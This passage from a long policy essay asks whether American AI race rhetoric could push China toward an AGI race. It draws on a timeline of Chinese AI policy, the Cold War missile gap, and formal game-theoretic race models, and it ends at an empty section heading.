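American companies such as OpenAI have used China in this way, and a Chinese developer that wants weaker safety rules or a larger share of its country's chips can likewise point to the United States. The legal paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation* treats the arms-race framing as an argument against regulation in both countries. Transformer reports that the race story appears to be distorting debates about AI governance in China as well as in the United States.

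This channel could work even if American talk contained no information. As Steve Hsu observed, a huge training run without approval from the top is a career risk in China. An official who proposes an AGI program when nobody else has one is taking a strange gamble. Once the US Congress has received the same proposal, that official looks prudent, and colleagues who argue for waiting have to explain themselves. The leaders might still give fast takeoff a 5% chance, but the arguments they hear and the people making them would have changed.

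The effect could also be weak. China's top leadership can ignore a lobby more easily than an American president facing an election, and much of the Chinese AI industry makes its money from ordinary customers. Other Chinese officials could use the same American speeches to argue for protecting domestic chipmakers, which might slow an AGI program. The speeches can draw China into a race this way only if a Chinese faction wants AGI in particular and is close to winning the policy debate.

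### Stopping the leader instead

A frightened rival won't necessarily race. Werner thought that if Chinese leaders accepted the American story but decided they couldn't catch up, they would have a growing incentive to halt everyone's progress, perhaps by disrupting the production of advanced chips. Most of those chips come from Taiwan, so Werner warned that Beijing might move against the island early.

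In the war games in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), players for the trailing state sometimes started a conflict when a rival was about to deploy a radically transformative AI. They wanted to avoid being locked into the winner's order, even when the leader had done careful work on safety. The games show what people find plausible when they play a government, which is weaker evidence than what governments do. But the players were following a logic that race talk supplies, in which an attack can seem cautious if second place means permanent subjugation.

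Rendall and colleagues give several reasons for doubting that a real government would go so far. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Policymakers are also likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which is dangerous in other ways but may make a preventive war less likely. An official American declaration would weaken both protections, because it would give Beijing reason to think that the research was not harmless and that serious people in Washington did not consider superintelligence fiction.

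Werner thinks that many who promote the competition expect a more hopeful outcome, in which a decisive American lead brings China to negotiate peacefully and share in the benefits. A rival might indeed settle if it thought it had no chance of winning and no good way to interfere. But it would also have to believe that the Americans would keep their side of the bargain once they were dominant, and talk of complete military superiority is unlikely to persuade it of that.

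### Is talk too cheap to matter?

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk when the speaker loses nothing if it is false, which gives listeners reason to discount it. Most race rhetoric is cheap talk. Suppose an American company would warn of a race with China 60% of the time if a fast takeoff were coming and 55% of the time if it were not, because the warning helps it win contracts either way. A listener who put the chance of a fast takeoff at 5% should raise it to only about 5.4% after hearing the warning. Chinese analysts should give such warnings less weight as they learn more about who funds them.

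This reply is strong against the prize channel but weaker against the other two. Chinese analysts might decide that every American executive is exaggerating for money and still expect the exaggeration to persuade Congress to fund a real program. In the domestic channel, a quotation can be useful to a Chinese ministry even if nobody involved thinks it is sincere.

Chinese analysts may find American talk of a race more credible when it is addressed to other Americans. A threat addressed to Beijing might be a bluff, and they would treat it as one. American officials and companies arguing with one another about budgets have less reason to perform for China, though they have other reasons to exaggerate.

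Another objection is that a rival able to build AGI must already know what it is. Chinese researchers read the same papers and train similar models, and Aschenbrenner expects Chinese leaders to recognize AGI's importance from the technology itself. This bears on the fifth premise, because if those leaders would have reached the same conclusion within a few months, American talk has changed very little.

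But a country's leaders can take years to act on what its engineers know. A Chinese leader can learn the argument for fast takeoff from a technical paper, but can learn whether Washington believes it only from what Americans say and do. Even if China's awakening is inevitable, its date matters. Katzke and Futerman argue that if China has not yet "woken up", the United States has no reason to race, since it has nobody to beat. Aschenbrenner could answer that China will wake soon and that the Americans should use the time they have. On that view, though, every year that China stays asleep is valuable, and publishing a call for a Manhattan Project risks waking it sooner.

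The last objection is that actions reveal more than rhetoric. A costly signal is an action that reveals a state's belief or intention because a state without it would not accept the cost. Spending hundreds of billions of dollars on a secure AGI laboratory would be such a signal. If that spending were ten times as likely in a world heading for fast takeoff as in one that was not, it would raise Beijing's estimate of the probability of fast takeoff from 5% to about 34%, even without any speeches. A recommendation that Congress ignores should have less effect over time.

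The objection is right about the relative strength of the two, but many American actions are ambiguous until someone explains them. Companies build large data centers for many reasons, so a new one might be only one and a half times as likely if fast takeoff were coming. Alone, it would raise Beijing's estimate of the chance of fast takeoff from 5% to about 7%. A speech that was twice as likely if fast takeoff were coming would raise it to 9.5%. If the two are independent, together they raise it to 14%, which is past the point of mobilizing, though neither would be enough alone. The combined effect may be larger if the speech explains what the data center is for.

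## Has American race talk changed what China does?

Chinese AI policy has changed several times since 2016, but American race talk is rarely the best explanation. Demonstrations of what AI can do explain most of the changes, and American chip controls explain some of China's push to make its own chips. The most direct evidence that race talk has mattered is a remark about safety rules, not AGI, that a Chinese participant made at a meeting in Shanghai in 2025.

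American race talk changed what Beijing does only if the talk came first and Beijing then did something it would not otherwise have done. Dates can rule out some explanations, but they can't prove that any one is right, because speeches, chip bans and new AI models have often come within weeks of one another.

| When | What happened | Chinese change | Likeliest main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to May 2017 | AlphaGo beat the world's best Go players | National AI plan, July 2017 | Demonstrated capability |
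| October 2022 | Washington restricted exports of advanced chips and chipmaking tools | A stronger push for Chinese-made chips | Export controls, added to an older policy |
| November 2022 | OpenAI released ChatGPT | The Politburo mentioned AGI, April 2023 | Demonstrated capability |
| November 2024 | The US-China commission called for an AGI program | None visible | None needed |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek released R1 | Travel limits on AI researchers | China's own capability |
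| July 2025 | The White House published its AI Action Plan | A global governance plan three days later | Earlier Chinese policy |
| Spring and summer 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos and Moonshot's Kimi K3 appeared | Xi warned of losing control of AI | Demonstrated capability |

### From AlphaGo to the chip controls

AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in China. Two months later the State Council published its national AI plan. The investor Kai-Fu Lee later called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment".

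American race talk can't explain China's plan, because most of that talk came after the plan and was partly a reaction to it. The plan covers industry, research, law and ethics, so officials had almost certainly begun drafting it before Ke Jie lost to AlphaGo. But American planning may have had some influence. In October 2016 the Obama White House published a report on preparing for AI. In a June 2026 collection from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, Lu Chuanying, an international relations scholar at Tongji University, treats this report as the start of systematic American planning for AGI.

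The chip controls of October 2022 are harder to classify because the US government both acted and explained why. Paul Triolo writes in The Cairo Review that national security adviser Jake Sullivan gave a speech that fall linking advanced computing to national security. The Biden administration then restricted chip exports and, over the next two years, added more products and many more Chinese companies to its lists. In April 2025 the Trump administration banned the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with the earlier rules.

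These controls were a costly signal, since American chipmakers lost sales. They clearly showed that Washington wanted to slow China down, but revealed much less about AGI. The first round came a month before ChatGPT. Triolo notes that officials justified the controls mainly by citing military uses, such as supercomputers that model weapons, so a Chinese analyst could have believed them without learning anything about takeoff.

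Triolo argues that the controls backfired by pushing Huawei and others to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China. He cites Eric Schmidt, who has come to believe they sped up Chinese technology. Triolo has long criticized the controls, and China set up its first national chip fund in 2014, eight years before they began. Still, the controls probably made some difference, because a company that can't buy foreign chips has to find others, whatever it thinks the ban means.

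Washington has since loosened the controls while keeping the race talk, which makes for a rough experiment. Beijing has been reluctant to let companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which suggests that Chinese officials learned from the earlier bans not to depend on a supplier that Washington could cut off again. In that sense the controls did work as a signal, but about relying on American companies rather than racing to AGI.

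### ChatGPT, the commission and DeepSeek

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the Politburo called in a meeting summary for attention to developing 通用人工智能, the looser Chinese term for AGI, and to preventing risks. *Situational Awareness* and the commission's recommendation came more than a year later, so neither could have caused this. ChatGPT probably did, although the chip controls, then only six months old, may have made the subject more urgent.

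The commission's November 2024 recommendation comes closest to a test of whether talk alone affects China, because Congress did not act on it. Chinese reactions to it are hard to find. Lu's list of American steps toward AGI includes the January 2025 order on AI infrastructure, the Action Plan and the Genesis Mission, but not the recommendation, which was more explicit about AGI than any of them. Lu seems to have been following presidential actions rather than an advisory commission's proposals.

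Lu also believes that Washington has been planning for AGI for a decade, but does not conclude that China must do the same. According to Lu, the United States concentrates its resources on ever stronger models, while China treats AGI as infrastructure to build into its economy. Lu considers both approaches rational given the countries' different circumstances. Lu is only one scholar, writing for a center that promotes dialogue with Americans, but Lu's example shows that a Chinese expert can believe the United States is pursuing AGI without recommending a race.

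At Davos on January 21, 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes the speech among many similar statements, so it may not have been a reply to the commission, even if it looks like one. MIRI, an American research group that wants an international halt to superintelligence development, has reason to select the encouraging statements.

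On the same day, Alexandr Wang of Scale AI ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling Trump that America must win the "AI war", as Transformer recounts. Ding could hardly have prepared his speech in response to that morning's newspaper, and the speech's message was not new. In July 2023, China's ambassador to the United Nations had urged the Security Council to keep AI from becoming a "runaway wild horse".

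DeepSeek had released R1 the day before, and the first visible reaction was American. David Sacks said the model showed that the race was very competitive and Trump had been right to cancel Biden's executive order on AI. In China, R1 would have given officials a reason to limit their researchers' travel even if no American had mentioned a race.

China's leaders also had domestic sources of information about takeoff. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025, warned at a Shanghai conference that July that people could lose control of AI through recursive self-improvement, according to the *Special Edition* of the newsletter AI Safety in China. If Zheng told the Politburo the same thing, its members did not need an American commission to learn of the idea.

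### What Samm Sacks heard in Shanghai

The White House published its Action Plan on July 23, 2025. China released a plan for global AI governance on July 26 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* (Mok, 2025) acknowledges that the timing may have been a coincidence. China could not have drafted an international governance plan in three days, and it had been asking for global rules since at least its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023.

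The American plan may have helped China present its own. An expert quoted by CNBC said that "two camps" were forming. In Global Times (2025), a Chinese expert rejected the charge that China's proposal was dividing the world and said the competition was between visions, to be judged by whose path appealed to other countries. If Washington says it wants dominance, Beijing can look better by offering cooperation. This effect of race talk would be on China's diplomacy rather than its plans for AGI.

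Samm Sacks of New America, who attended the Shanghai conference, told Transformer that a Chinese participant at one of its meetings pointed out that the American plan opened by declaring a race for global dominance in AI. The participant said this made things very hard for people in China who were trying to argue for safety guardrails.

The remark is valuable because the speaker seems to have known the Chinese debate from the inside, and it fits the domestic channel, in which American statements help one Chinese faction against another. But the participant is anonymous, and the account is secondhand. Sacks was already a critic of the race story, and a Chinese advocate of guardrails had good reason to ask Americans to tone down the race rhetoric.

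The damage is also hard to see in what China did next. The governance plan released that week contained detailed safety proposals, and Chinese leaders talked more about safety over the following year. The participant could still be right. Chinese companies might have faced stricter rules by now if the American plan had opened differently, and AI Safety in China noted that it was unclear how Beijing would carry out its proposals. Even so, a harder debate over guardrails would be a much smaller effect than a crash program.

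### The shocks of 2026

Anthropic's Mythos, announced in the spring of 2026, was a different kind of message. It found a security flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system used for firewalls because of its reputation for security. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take complete control of a machine. The historian Ferguson (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* that this can hardly have reassured Xi, since China would have nothing comparable for at least six months.

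Ferguson thinks Xi might respond by asserting control over Taiwan and its chip factories before the United States could launch a devastating cyberattack. His evidence about Xi's thinking is thin. He cites an article in which Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more research on the risks of frontier technologies and special protection for strategic assets, but any security minister might have written that. Xi and Trump had also agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start government talks on AI, according to the Tsinghua collection, though Ferguson doubts the summit reassured Xi much.

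Xi's language about risk changed more clearly. In January 2026 he warned the Politburo about losing control of new technologies in general. At the World AI Conference on July 17 he applied that warning to AI. This was his first known public mention of the danger of losing control of AI, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*. Moonshot released Kimi K3 during the same conference.

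Xiaomeng Lu of the consulting firm Eurasia Group, writing in the same collection, argues that while Chinese models lagged, Chinese officials saw the safety of the underlying models as a distant concern and thought it was enough to regulate their uses. Now that the models are close to the frontier, she says, the dangers are China's own problem, and a government that wants to lead on global AI rules has to address them. She leaves open whether the shift is sincere or opportunistic. Neither explanation depends on American race talk, although American alarm about AI safety may have contributed.

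Some Chinese scholars describe the kind of cycle critics of race rhetoric fear, but in military AI. Qi Haotian of Peking University writes in the Tsinghua collection that China and the United States each fear falling behind, so a new deployment by one pushes the other to match or exceed it. Qi considers this worse than a security dilemma because neither country is satisfied with the status quo and both hope the technology will shift it in their favor. If Qi is right, softer language would not remove the main cause. In the same collection, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua gives more weight to language, arguing that treating China purely as a rival makes safety cooperation politically harder in Washington.

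### The missile gap

The "missile gap", which Obsolete compared to the commission's claim about China, is a useful test because historians can now study both sides. It began in 1957, when the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik. American analysts had already predicted a "bomber gap", partly because the Soviets had flown the same planes repeatedly over foreign observers at a 1955 air show. When the CIA showed that Soviet factories weren't building so many bombers, others concluded that they must be building missiles instead, and kept the estimate at 500. The journalist Fred Kaplan told this story on a panel recorded in the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*.

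In late 1957 the Air Force expected the Soviet Union to have 500 ICBMs by 1960, and the CIA expected 100. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, and the United States never had fewer in that period. Until January 1960, the Pentagon estimated how many missiles the Soviets could build, not how many they probably would. People who infer from China's data centers that China is racing to AGI risk the same mistake of treating what a country could do as what it will do.

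The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles "like sausages". He was bluffing because he was behind. The historian Timothy Naftali told the panel that Soviet records from the period show leaders worrying about apartment balconies that kept collapsing. In late 1959 Khrushchev decided to cut conventional forces, spend more on consumers and focus military investment on missiles that would take years to develop.

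Kaplan said that by about March 1961, senior American officials understood that there was no missile gap, or that it was in their favor. In September, new intelligence estimates confirmed this to President Kennedy, according to the CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*. Definitive satellite evidence came late in the year, according to Day's *Of myths and missiles*.

But Kennedy had already tripled the rate at which the United States built Polaris missile submarines and doubled its capacity to produce Minuteman ICBMs. Kahan and Long (1972), in *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, found that his administration kept these plans after publicly exposing the myth. Defense secretary Robert McNamara called them a "hedge" against a Soviet buildup that might still come. Naftali said the reasons were political. The United States went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

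When a senior Pentagon official publicly described America's nuclear superiority in October 1961, the Soviet defense minister accused the United States of preparing a surprise attack. Kahan and Long think Khrushchev put shorter-range missiles in Cuba mainly to correct the imbalance, because this was faster and cheaper than a crash program of ICBMs, which he would not pay for. They think he also had other motives, such as protecting Cuba from invasion. After he had to withdraw the missiles in 1962, the Soviet leadership was even more determined to catch up, and by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more ICBMs than the United States.

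People still disagree about how much of that later buildup the Americans caused. Kaplan said the 1,000 missiles may have spurred the Soviets to match them, but others think the Soviets would have built as many anyway. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021), a think tank that favors strong nuclear forces, argues that American restraint has not produced restraint in return. One of its examples is the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses, which supporters told the Senate would stop further Soviet ICBM deployments.

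The missile gap only partly supports the critics of race rhetoric. The Soviet Union was already building ICBMs, so the case can show how a false claim might enlarge a race, but not how it might start one. Khrushchev was alarmed by the missiles Americans built because of the claim and by their public talk of superiority, not by the claim itself, which he wanted them to believe. The commission's call for an AGI program has not led to anything like those missiles.

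### What would settle the matter

The evidence that American talk has pushed China toward an AGI race is weak. There is a plausible mechanism, and one witness has described a related effect, but China is not known to have decided to race. The evidence that the talk has had no effect is also weak. Only two years have passed since the commission's recommendation, while the Soviet Union took most of a decade to catch up after Kennedy's buildup. Chinese leaders also don't publish their deliberations.

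Historians learned what Khrushchev told his colleagues in early 1962 when records became available about four decades later. The Chinese equivalents would be minutes of the Politburo Standing Committee and the intelligence briefings its members received on American AI. Drafts of the AI+ Initiative, which Beijing published a month after the Action Plan, would be especially useful. If officials cut safety provisions from the drafts in late July 2025 and cited the American plan in their notes, the participant in Shanghai would have been right.

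A survey experiment could provide an answer sooner. Researchers would show a random half of a group of Chinese policy specialists the Action Plan with its opening line about a race, and show the other half the plan without that line. They would then ask everyone about guardrails and a national AGI program. Any clear difference in the answers would probably be due to the opening line. But both groups would already have heard years of race talk, so the experiment would measure only the effect of hearing a little more. The specialists also wouldn't have to pay for a crash program, as China's leaders would.

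The most informative event would be a large change in American talk while chip controls and AI capabilities stayed roughly the same. For example, Congress might endorse a national AGI program long before anyone began building it. If Beijing then started to gather its companies' chips into a single project within a few months, with no earlier sign of planning to do so, the talk would be the best explanation. The construction of the American program would be a better explanation if Beijing waited until that was under way.

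## Is a race safer when each side knows where the other stands?

A race is not always safer when each side knows where the other stands. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the founding formal model of a race to powerful AI, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) found that teams were often more likely to cause a disaster if they knew how capable their rivals were. Later models, which add luck or suspicion, give mixed results. Nearly all this work is about information on capability (how far along each side is), while the argument over race rhetoric is mostly about information on stakes (what AGI is worth to whoever gets it first). A government can know exactly how good its rival's models are without knowing whether superintelligence would let anyone dominate.

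### The precipice model

Several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. Each starts with a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with a probability equal to its team's safety level. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

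A team gets 1 point if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity toward the rival. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, while a team with enmity 1 regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

The size of µ determines how much a team can gain by dropping precautions. If µ is 10, dropping all of them moves a team up by only a tenth of the range of capability. If µ is 0.5, a team that takes no precautions beats any team that takes all of them.

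Armstrong and colleagues then look for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know. Here *n* is the number of teams, *x* is a team's own capability and Δ is the leader's advantage in capability over the runner-up. Safety levels can't exceed 1.

| What each team knows | Safety level chosen | Chance of disaster with two teams |
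|---|---|---|
| No one's capability, not even its own | µ/(*en*) | 1 − µ/(2*e*), or zero once µ reaches 2*e* |
| Only its own | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − 2µ/(3(*e* + 1)), or (*e* + 1)²/(3µ²) once µ reaches *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e* for the leader | 1 − µ/(3*e*), plus (µ − *e*)³/(3*e*µ²) once µ exceeds *e* |

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and µ is 2. If neither knows anything about capability, both choose complete safety. A team that cut its safety level from 1 to 0.9 would raise its chance of winning by 5 percentage points, which is worth about 0.05 points. But it would have won half the time anyway, and those wins would now carry a 10% chance of disaster, which would lose it the same 0.05 points on average.

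If each team knows its own capability, it sets its safety level at half that number. A team at 1.8 chooses 0.9, because it will probably win even if it is careful. A team at 0.4 chooses 0.2, because it can win only by taking risks. Averaged over all possible draws, the chance of disaster is 33%.

If both capabilities are public, the average chance of disaster rises to 42%. For example, if two teams have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.6 and the stronger one chooses complete safety, its score is 0.8, and the weaker team can beat it with a safety level just under 0.8. The stronger team has to cut its own precautions to prevent this, which tempts the weaker team to cut further. They stop when the leader's safety level falls to 0.2, because the runner-up could then win only by abandoning precautions altogether. The chance of disaster is then 80%. If each team had known only its own capability, the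 same leader would have chosen a safety level of 0.9, and the chance would have been 10%.

Public information can also calm a race. If the teams are at 1.5 and 0.3, the leader sees that nobody can catch it and takes no risk at all. With private information it would have accepted a 25% chance of disaster in order to beat a rival it couldn't see. The overall effect of publicity depends on how often the teams turn out to be close, and on the other two numbers in the model:

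| µ | Enmity | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

With µ at 1 and enmity at 0.5, public information is safer than private. As µ grows, private information becomes much safer, because the winner is then dangerous only if both teams have drawn low capabilities. Under public information, the winner is dangerous if the teams' capabilities are close, even when both are high.

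Ignorance looks safest in every row, but nobody can choose it. Armstrong and colleagues thought AI teams in 2013 were close to ignorant, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true of companies that have since spent years measuring how much their models improve with more computing power.

Having more teams usually makes things worse. With five teams, µ at 2 and enmity at 1, the chance of disaster is about two-thirds with either private or public information, and even complete ignorance no longer prevents it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, similarly presents a newer model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources toward speed. That matters if the AGI race is mainly between American companies, as some critics in this debate believe.

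### What luck changes

In the precipice model, the team with the highest score always wins. Research seldom works like that, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the trailing state a chance of winning. In their two-state model, a state that leads by *d* in score wins with probability 1/(1 + exp(−*md*)), where *m* is the "decisiveness" of the race. With a lead of 0.2, a state wins 55% of the time if *m* is 1, 73% if it is 5, and 98% if it is 20. As *m* grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 precipice model.

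This mostly restores the case for openness. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with µ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when *m* is above about 6. At that point, a lead of 0.2 wins roughly three times in four. At lower values of *m*, luck matters more, so two states that know they are closely matched gain little by cutting corners, and both quickly become more careful. States that know only their own capability expect a wider gap, so a little extra luck barely changes their odds and they are slower to adjust.

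Openness also works less well if the loser can cause a disaster too, for example by testing a dangerous system before the race ends. Each state then controls only part of the danger and has less reason to take precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that this version of the race is riskier whatever the states know. It probably describes AI better, since several companies in both countries are running powerful systems at once.

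Their historical cases are less convincing than the mathematics. They argue that a credible Soviet disclosure might have prevented the American buildup that followed the supposed missile gap, but President Kennedy continued the buildup even after learning that the gap wasn't real. They also argue that South Africa avoided setting off a race by building nuclear weapons in secret from 1979 on, but few of its neighbors could have built a bomb in response even if they had known.

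Sputnik fits better. President Eisenhower gave the American satellite program low priority while Soviet progress was hidden. The Soviet launch in October 1957 showed that the two countries were close in the race, and the United States launched its own satellite four months later.

The atomic bomb illustrates decisiveness. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons. More effort might have achieved nothing, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk enough for the US government to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it increased funding enormously. The physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that this was very unlikely, and the first test went ahead in 1945 despite some remaining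 unease.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that governments will think a race more decisive when they expect rapid and certain progress. If so, a government that believes in a fast takeoff will act as though *m* were high, and in the model, public knowledge of a close race is most dangerous when *m* is high. Race rhetoric that includes a definite date for AGI could therefore make openness about capability riskier, even if nobody's capability has changed. Emery-Xu and colleagues warn that giving in to unfounded hype about a technology may raise the risk needlessly.

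A wide gap can also be dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a lagging state won't use a risky technology before it catches up, provided that the rivalry is moderate or the state isn't very capable. But when enmity is high, a larger gap brings more risk, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of this work. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a similar case, in which the leader is far enough ahead to pause but the laggard sees the pause as its only chance to overtake. An American announcement of a big lead could have this effect on China if China feared losing, but would be unlikely to if China were content to follow.

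### Hidden progress and doubts about the rival

Several models from 2025 and 2026 treat a race as unfolding over time, so each side can react to what it learns. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at its own pace. Once the more advanced firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, there is a constant risk of a disaster that would ruin both firms. The model is about companies, but Fudenberg and Koh think it might also apply to the United States and China.

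Let *g* be the speed of safety research as a share of the top speed of development, α the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. If the danger is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms can't sustain restraint. Between that level and (1 − *g*)α, they might race or keep pace with safety research, depending on what each expects of the other. Above (1 − *g*)α, restraint can still last, but racing regardless of what happens is no longer an equilibrium.

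Hidden progress matters when firms think the danger is moderate. A firm that can conceal its best models for long enough can build a lead before its rival responds, so restraint lasts only if each firm can quickly discover the other's progress. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could speed up that discovery. When firms think the danger is low, openness doesn't help, because each would race even if it could see everything the other was doing.

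Which range the firms are in depends on the stakes. Suppose *g* is one half, α is 2 and β is 1. The middle range then runs from 0.5 to 1, so restraint is possible at a danger of 0.9. If both firms come to believe that progress matters twice as much, α becomes 4, β becomes 2, and the middle range runs from 1 to 2. The same danger of 0.9 is then too low for restraint, even with inspections.

The same economists had already studied distrust in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). In that model, each firm chooses when to stop for good, and its rival finds out only after a delay. Each also suspects that the other may be a type that never stops. This model is closer to the debate over race rhetoric because each firm is unsure of its rival's intentions, and a government that has announced that second place would be intolerable looks a lot like the type that never stops.

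If there is too little trust, both firms race until disaster strikes. With a bit more trust, a modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse, though a large one could make them better. In one of the paper's numerical examples, a year of racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster (taking the model's unit of time as a year), and each firm thinks there is only about an 8% chance that its rival would ever stop. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 years to arrive on average, both firms may still stop at once, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If the news takes between seven months and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops and disaster is certain. If it takes less than about seven months, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a reasonable rival will soon follow.

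Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, asks when a state that is already in a race will deploy AGI. Suppose that deploying uses up 1 unit of value, the AI has a 50% chance of being safe, and the loser gets nothing. A state that expects its rival to deploy if it doesn't will try to go first whenever the prize is worth more than 2 units. The harm from a disaster doesn't affect this decision, because the state would suffer it whoever deployed. If a disaster would do each state 10 units of harm, both will try to deploy first for any prize between 2 and 12, even though they should expect to lose on average by doing so. If the harm would be 100 units, the same is true for any prize between 2 and 102.

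Tan also lets the two sides disagree about safety. If a state thinks its own AI has a 60% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 50% chance, and a disaster would mean a loss of 10 units, then going first is worth an extra 1 unit to it. That cancels the full cost of deploying, so the state would go first for almost any prize. Talk about the danger of superintelligence can discourage racing in simpler models, but here it encourages a government to race if that government is sure it would be more careful than its rival. People who say that a responsible country must get there first are making this argument.

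### What changes if one side has not entered

All of these models begin with two or more sides already trying to win. *Against racing to AGI* separates the assumption that a rival is racing, or probably will, from the belief that AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage, and argues that a state's conduct can influence whether its rival races. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they leave the decision to enter the race out of their model. They also assume that both states agree on how decisive the race is. They suggest a version in which each state is unsure of the other's view, and expect that a state might then cut corners only because it thinks its rival believes a small lead will be decisive.

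A small addition to the precipice model gives a rough idea of what a second state's entry would change. Suppose one state is already developing AGI and another is deciding whether to join, before it knows how capable it would be. If the second state stays out, the first has no rival and takes full precautions. If the second state joins, the two race with private information, equal enmity and µ set to 2.

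| Enmity | Average payoff from entering | Payoff from staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 |

At enmity 0.2, the state stays out of the race even if a crash program is free. If a program costs 0.2 on the same scale, the state also stays out at enmity 0.5 but joins at 1, which raises the chance of disaster from zero to 33%. These numbers are only illustrative, because an indifferent China would presumably see less at stake than Washington does, and a lone developer can still make mistakes.

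Beliefs about takeoff enter the model through enmity. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that enmity can be high because two states are bitter rivals, or because the technology would give the winner great power over the loser. Enmity between China and the United States could therefore rise from 0.2 to 1 without any increase in dislike, if both became convinced that superintelligence would let one of them disarm the other. The finding that higher enmity brings more risk, whatever the sides know about capability, therefore still holds when the subject is beliefs about takeoff. It becomes more important, because enmity now affects whether there is a race at all.

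How dangerous it is to know that a race is close depends on enmity, or how bad each side thinks it would be to lose. With public information, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead and *e* is enmity. The leader therefore needs a lead of 1 to choose complete safety when enmity is 1, but only 0.1 when enmity is 0.1. Two countries with nearly equal AI can be quite safe as long as neither thinks second place would be a catastrophe. Because Chinese models are already close to American ones, news about the stakes is more dangerous than it would be if China were ten years behind.

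Tan's result that the size of the disaster doesn't matter no longer holds if the rival is indifferent. If China would not deploy AGI anyway, the United States avoids the risk by waiting, so the full size of the disaster counts in its decision. In the example above, Washington should then wait until the prize is worth 12 instead of 2. But it would have to know that China was indifferent and be fairly sure that China would stay that way.

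Ignorance also loses its advantage, because a state that knows nothing about its rival may enter a race out of fear. Albert Einstein, who had urged Roosevelt to take the possibility of an atomic bomb seriously, told Newsweek in 1947 that he "would have done nothing for the bomb" had he known that Germany would fail to build one. The most useful thing he could have learned was that Germany was barely racing, and models that assume every side is racing can't measure the value of that information.

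In practice, a government often can't reveal what it can do separately from what the technology might be worth. Sputnik showed Americans that Soviet rockets were good, and it probably also persuaded many of them that space was worth competing over. A demonstration of a powerful AI system likewise shows a rival both what its owner can do and what the technology might be worth. A count of chips in a data center reveals less about the technology's value, so governments that want to disclose their capability without drawing attention to that value would do better to exchange numbers than to stage demonstrations.

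## When does a state gain from revealing, downplaying or concealing its takeoff beliefs?

A government that privately expects a fast takeoff has the most to gain from saying so when its rival is already racing, and the most to lose when its rival is indifferent but persuadable. It can reveal the belief and explain its reasons, downplay it by claiming to expect less than it does, or conceal it by keeping quiet about takeoff, perhaps while talking freely about AI as an industry.

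In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon adopted the economist John Harsanyi's principle that two fully rational people with the same information should reach the same estimate. If they disagree, one of them must know something the other doesn't. Fearon allowed that real governments might also disagree because a question is hard and their analysts cope with it differently. Disagreement about takeoff is probably mostly of this second kind, since Chinese and American researchers read the same papers. So a government might hide its own conclusion, which its rival could reach independently at any time, as well as any evidence it may have that the rival can't easily get, such as test results from an unreleased model.

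### What speaking can gain

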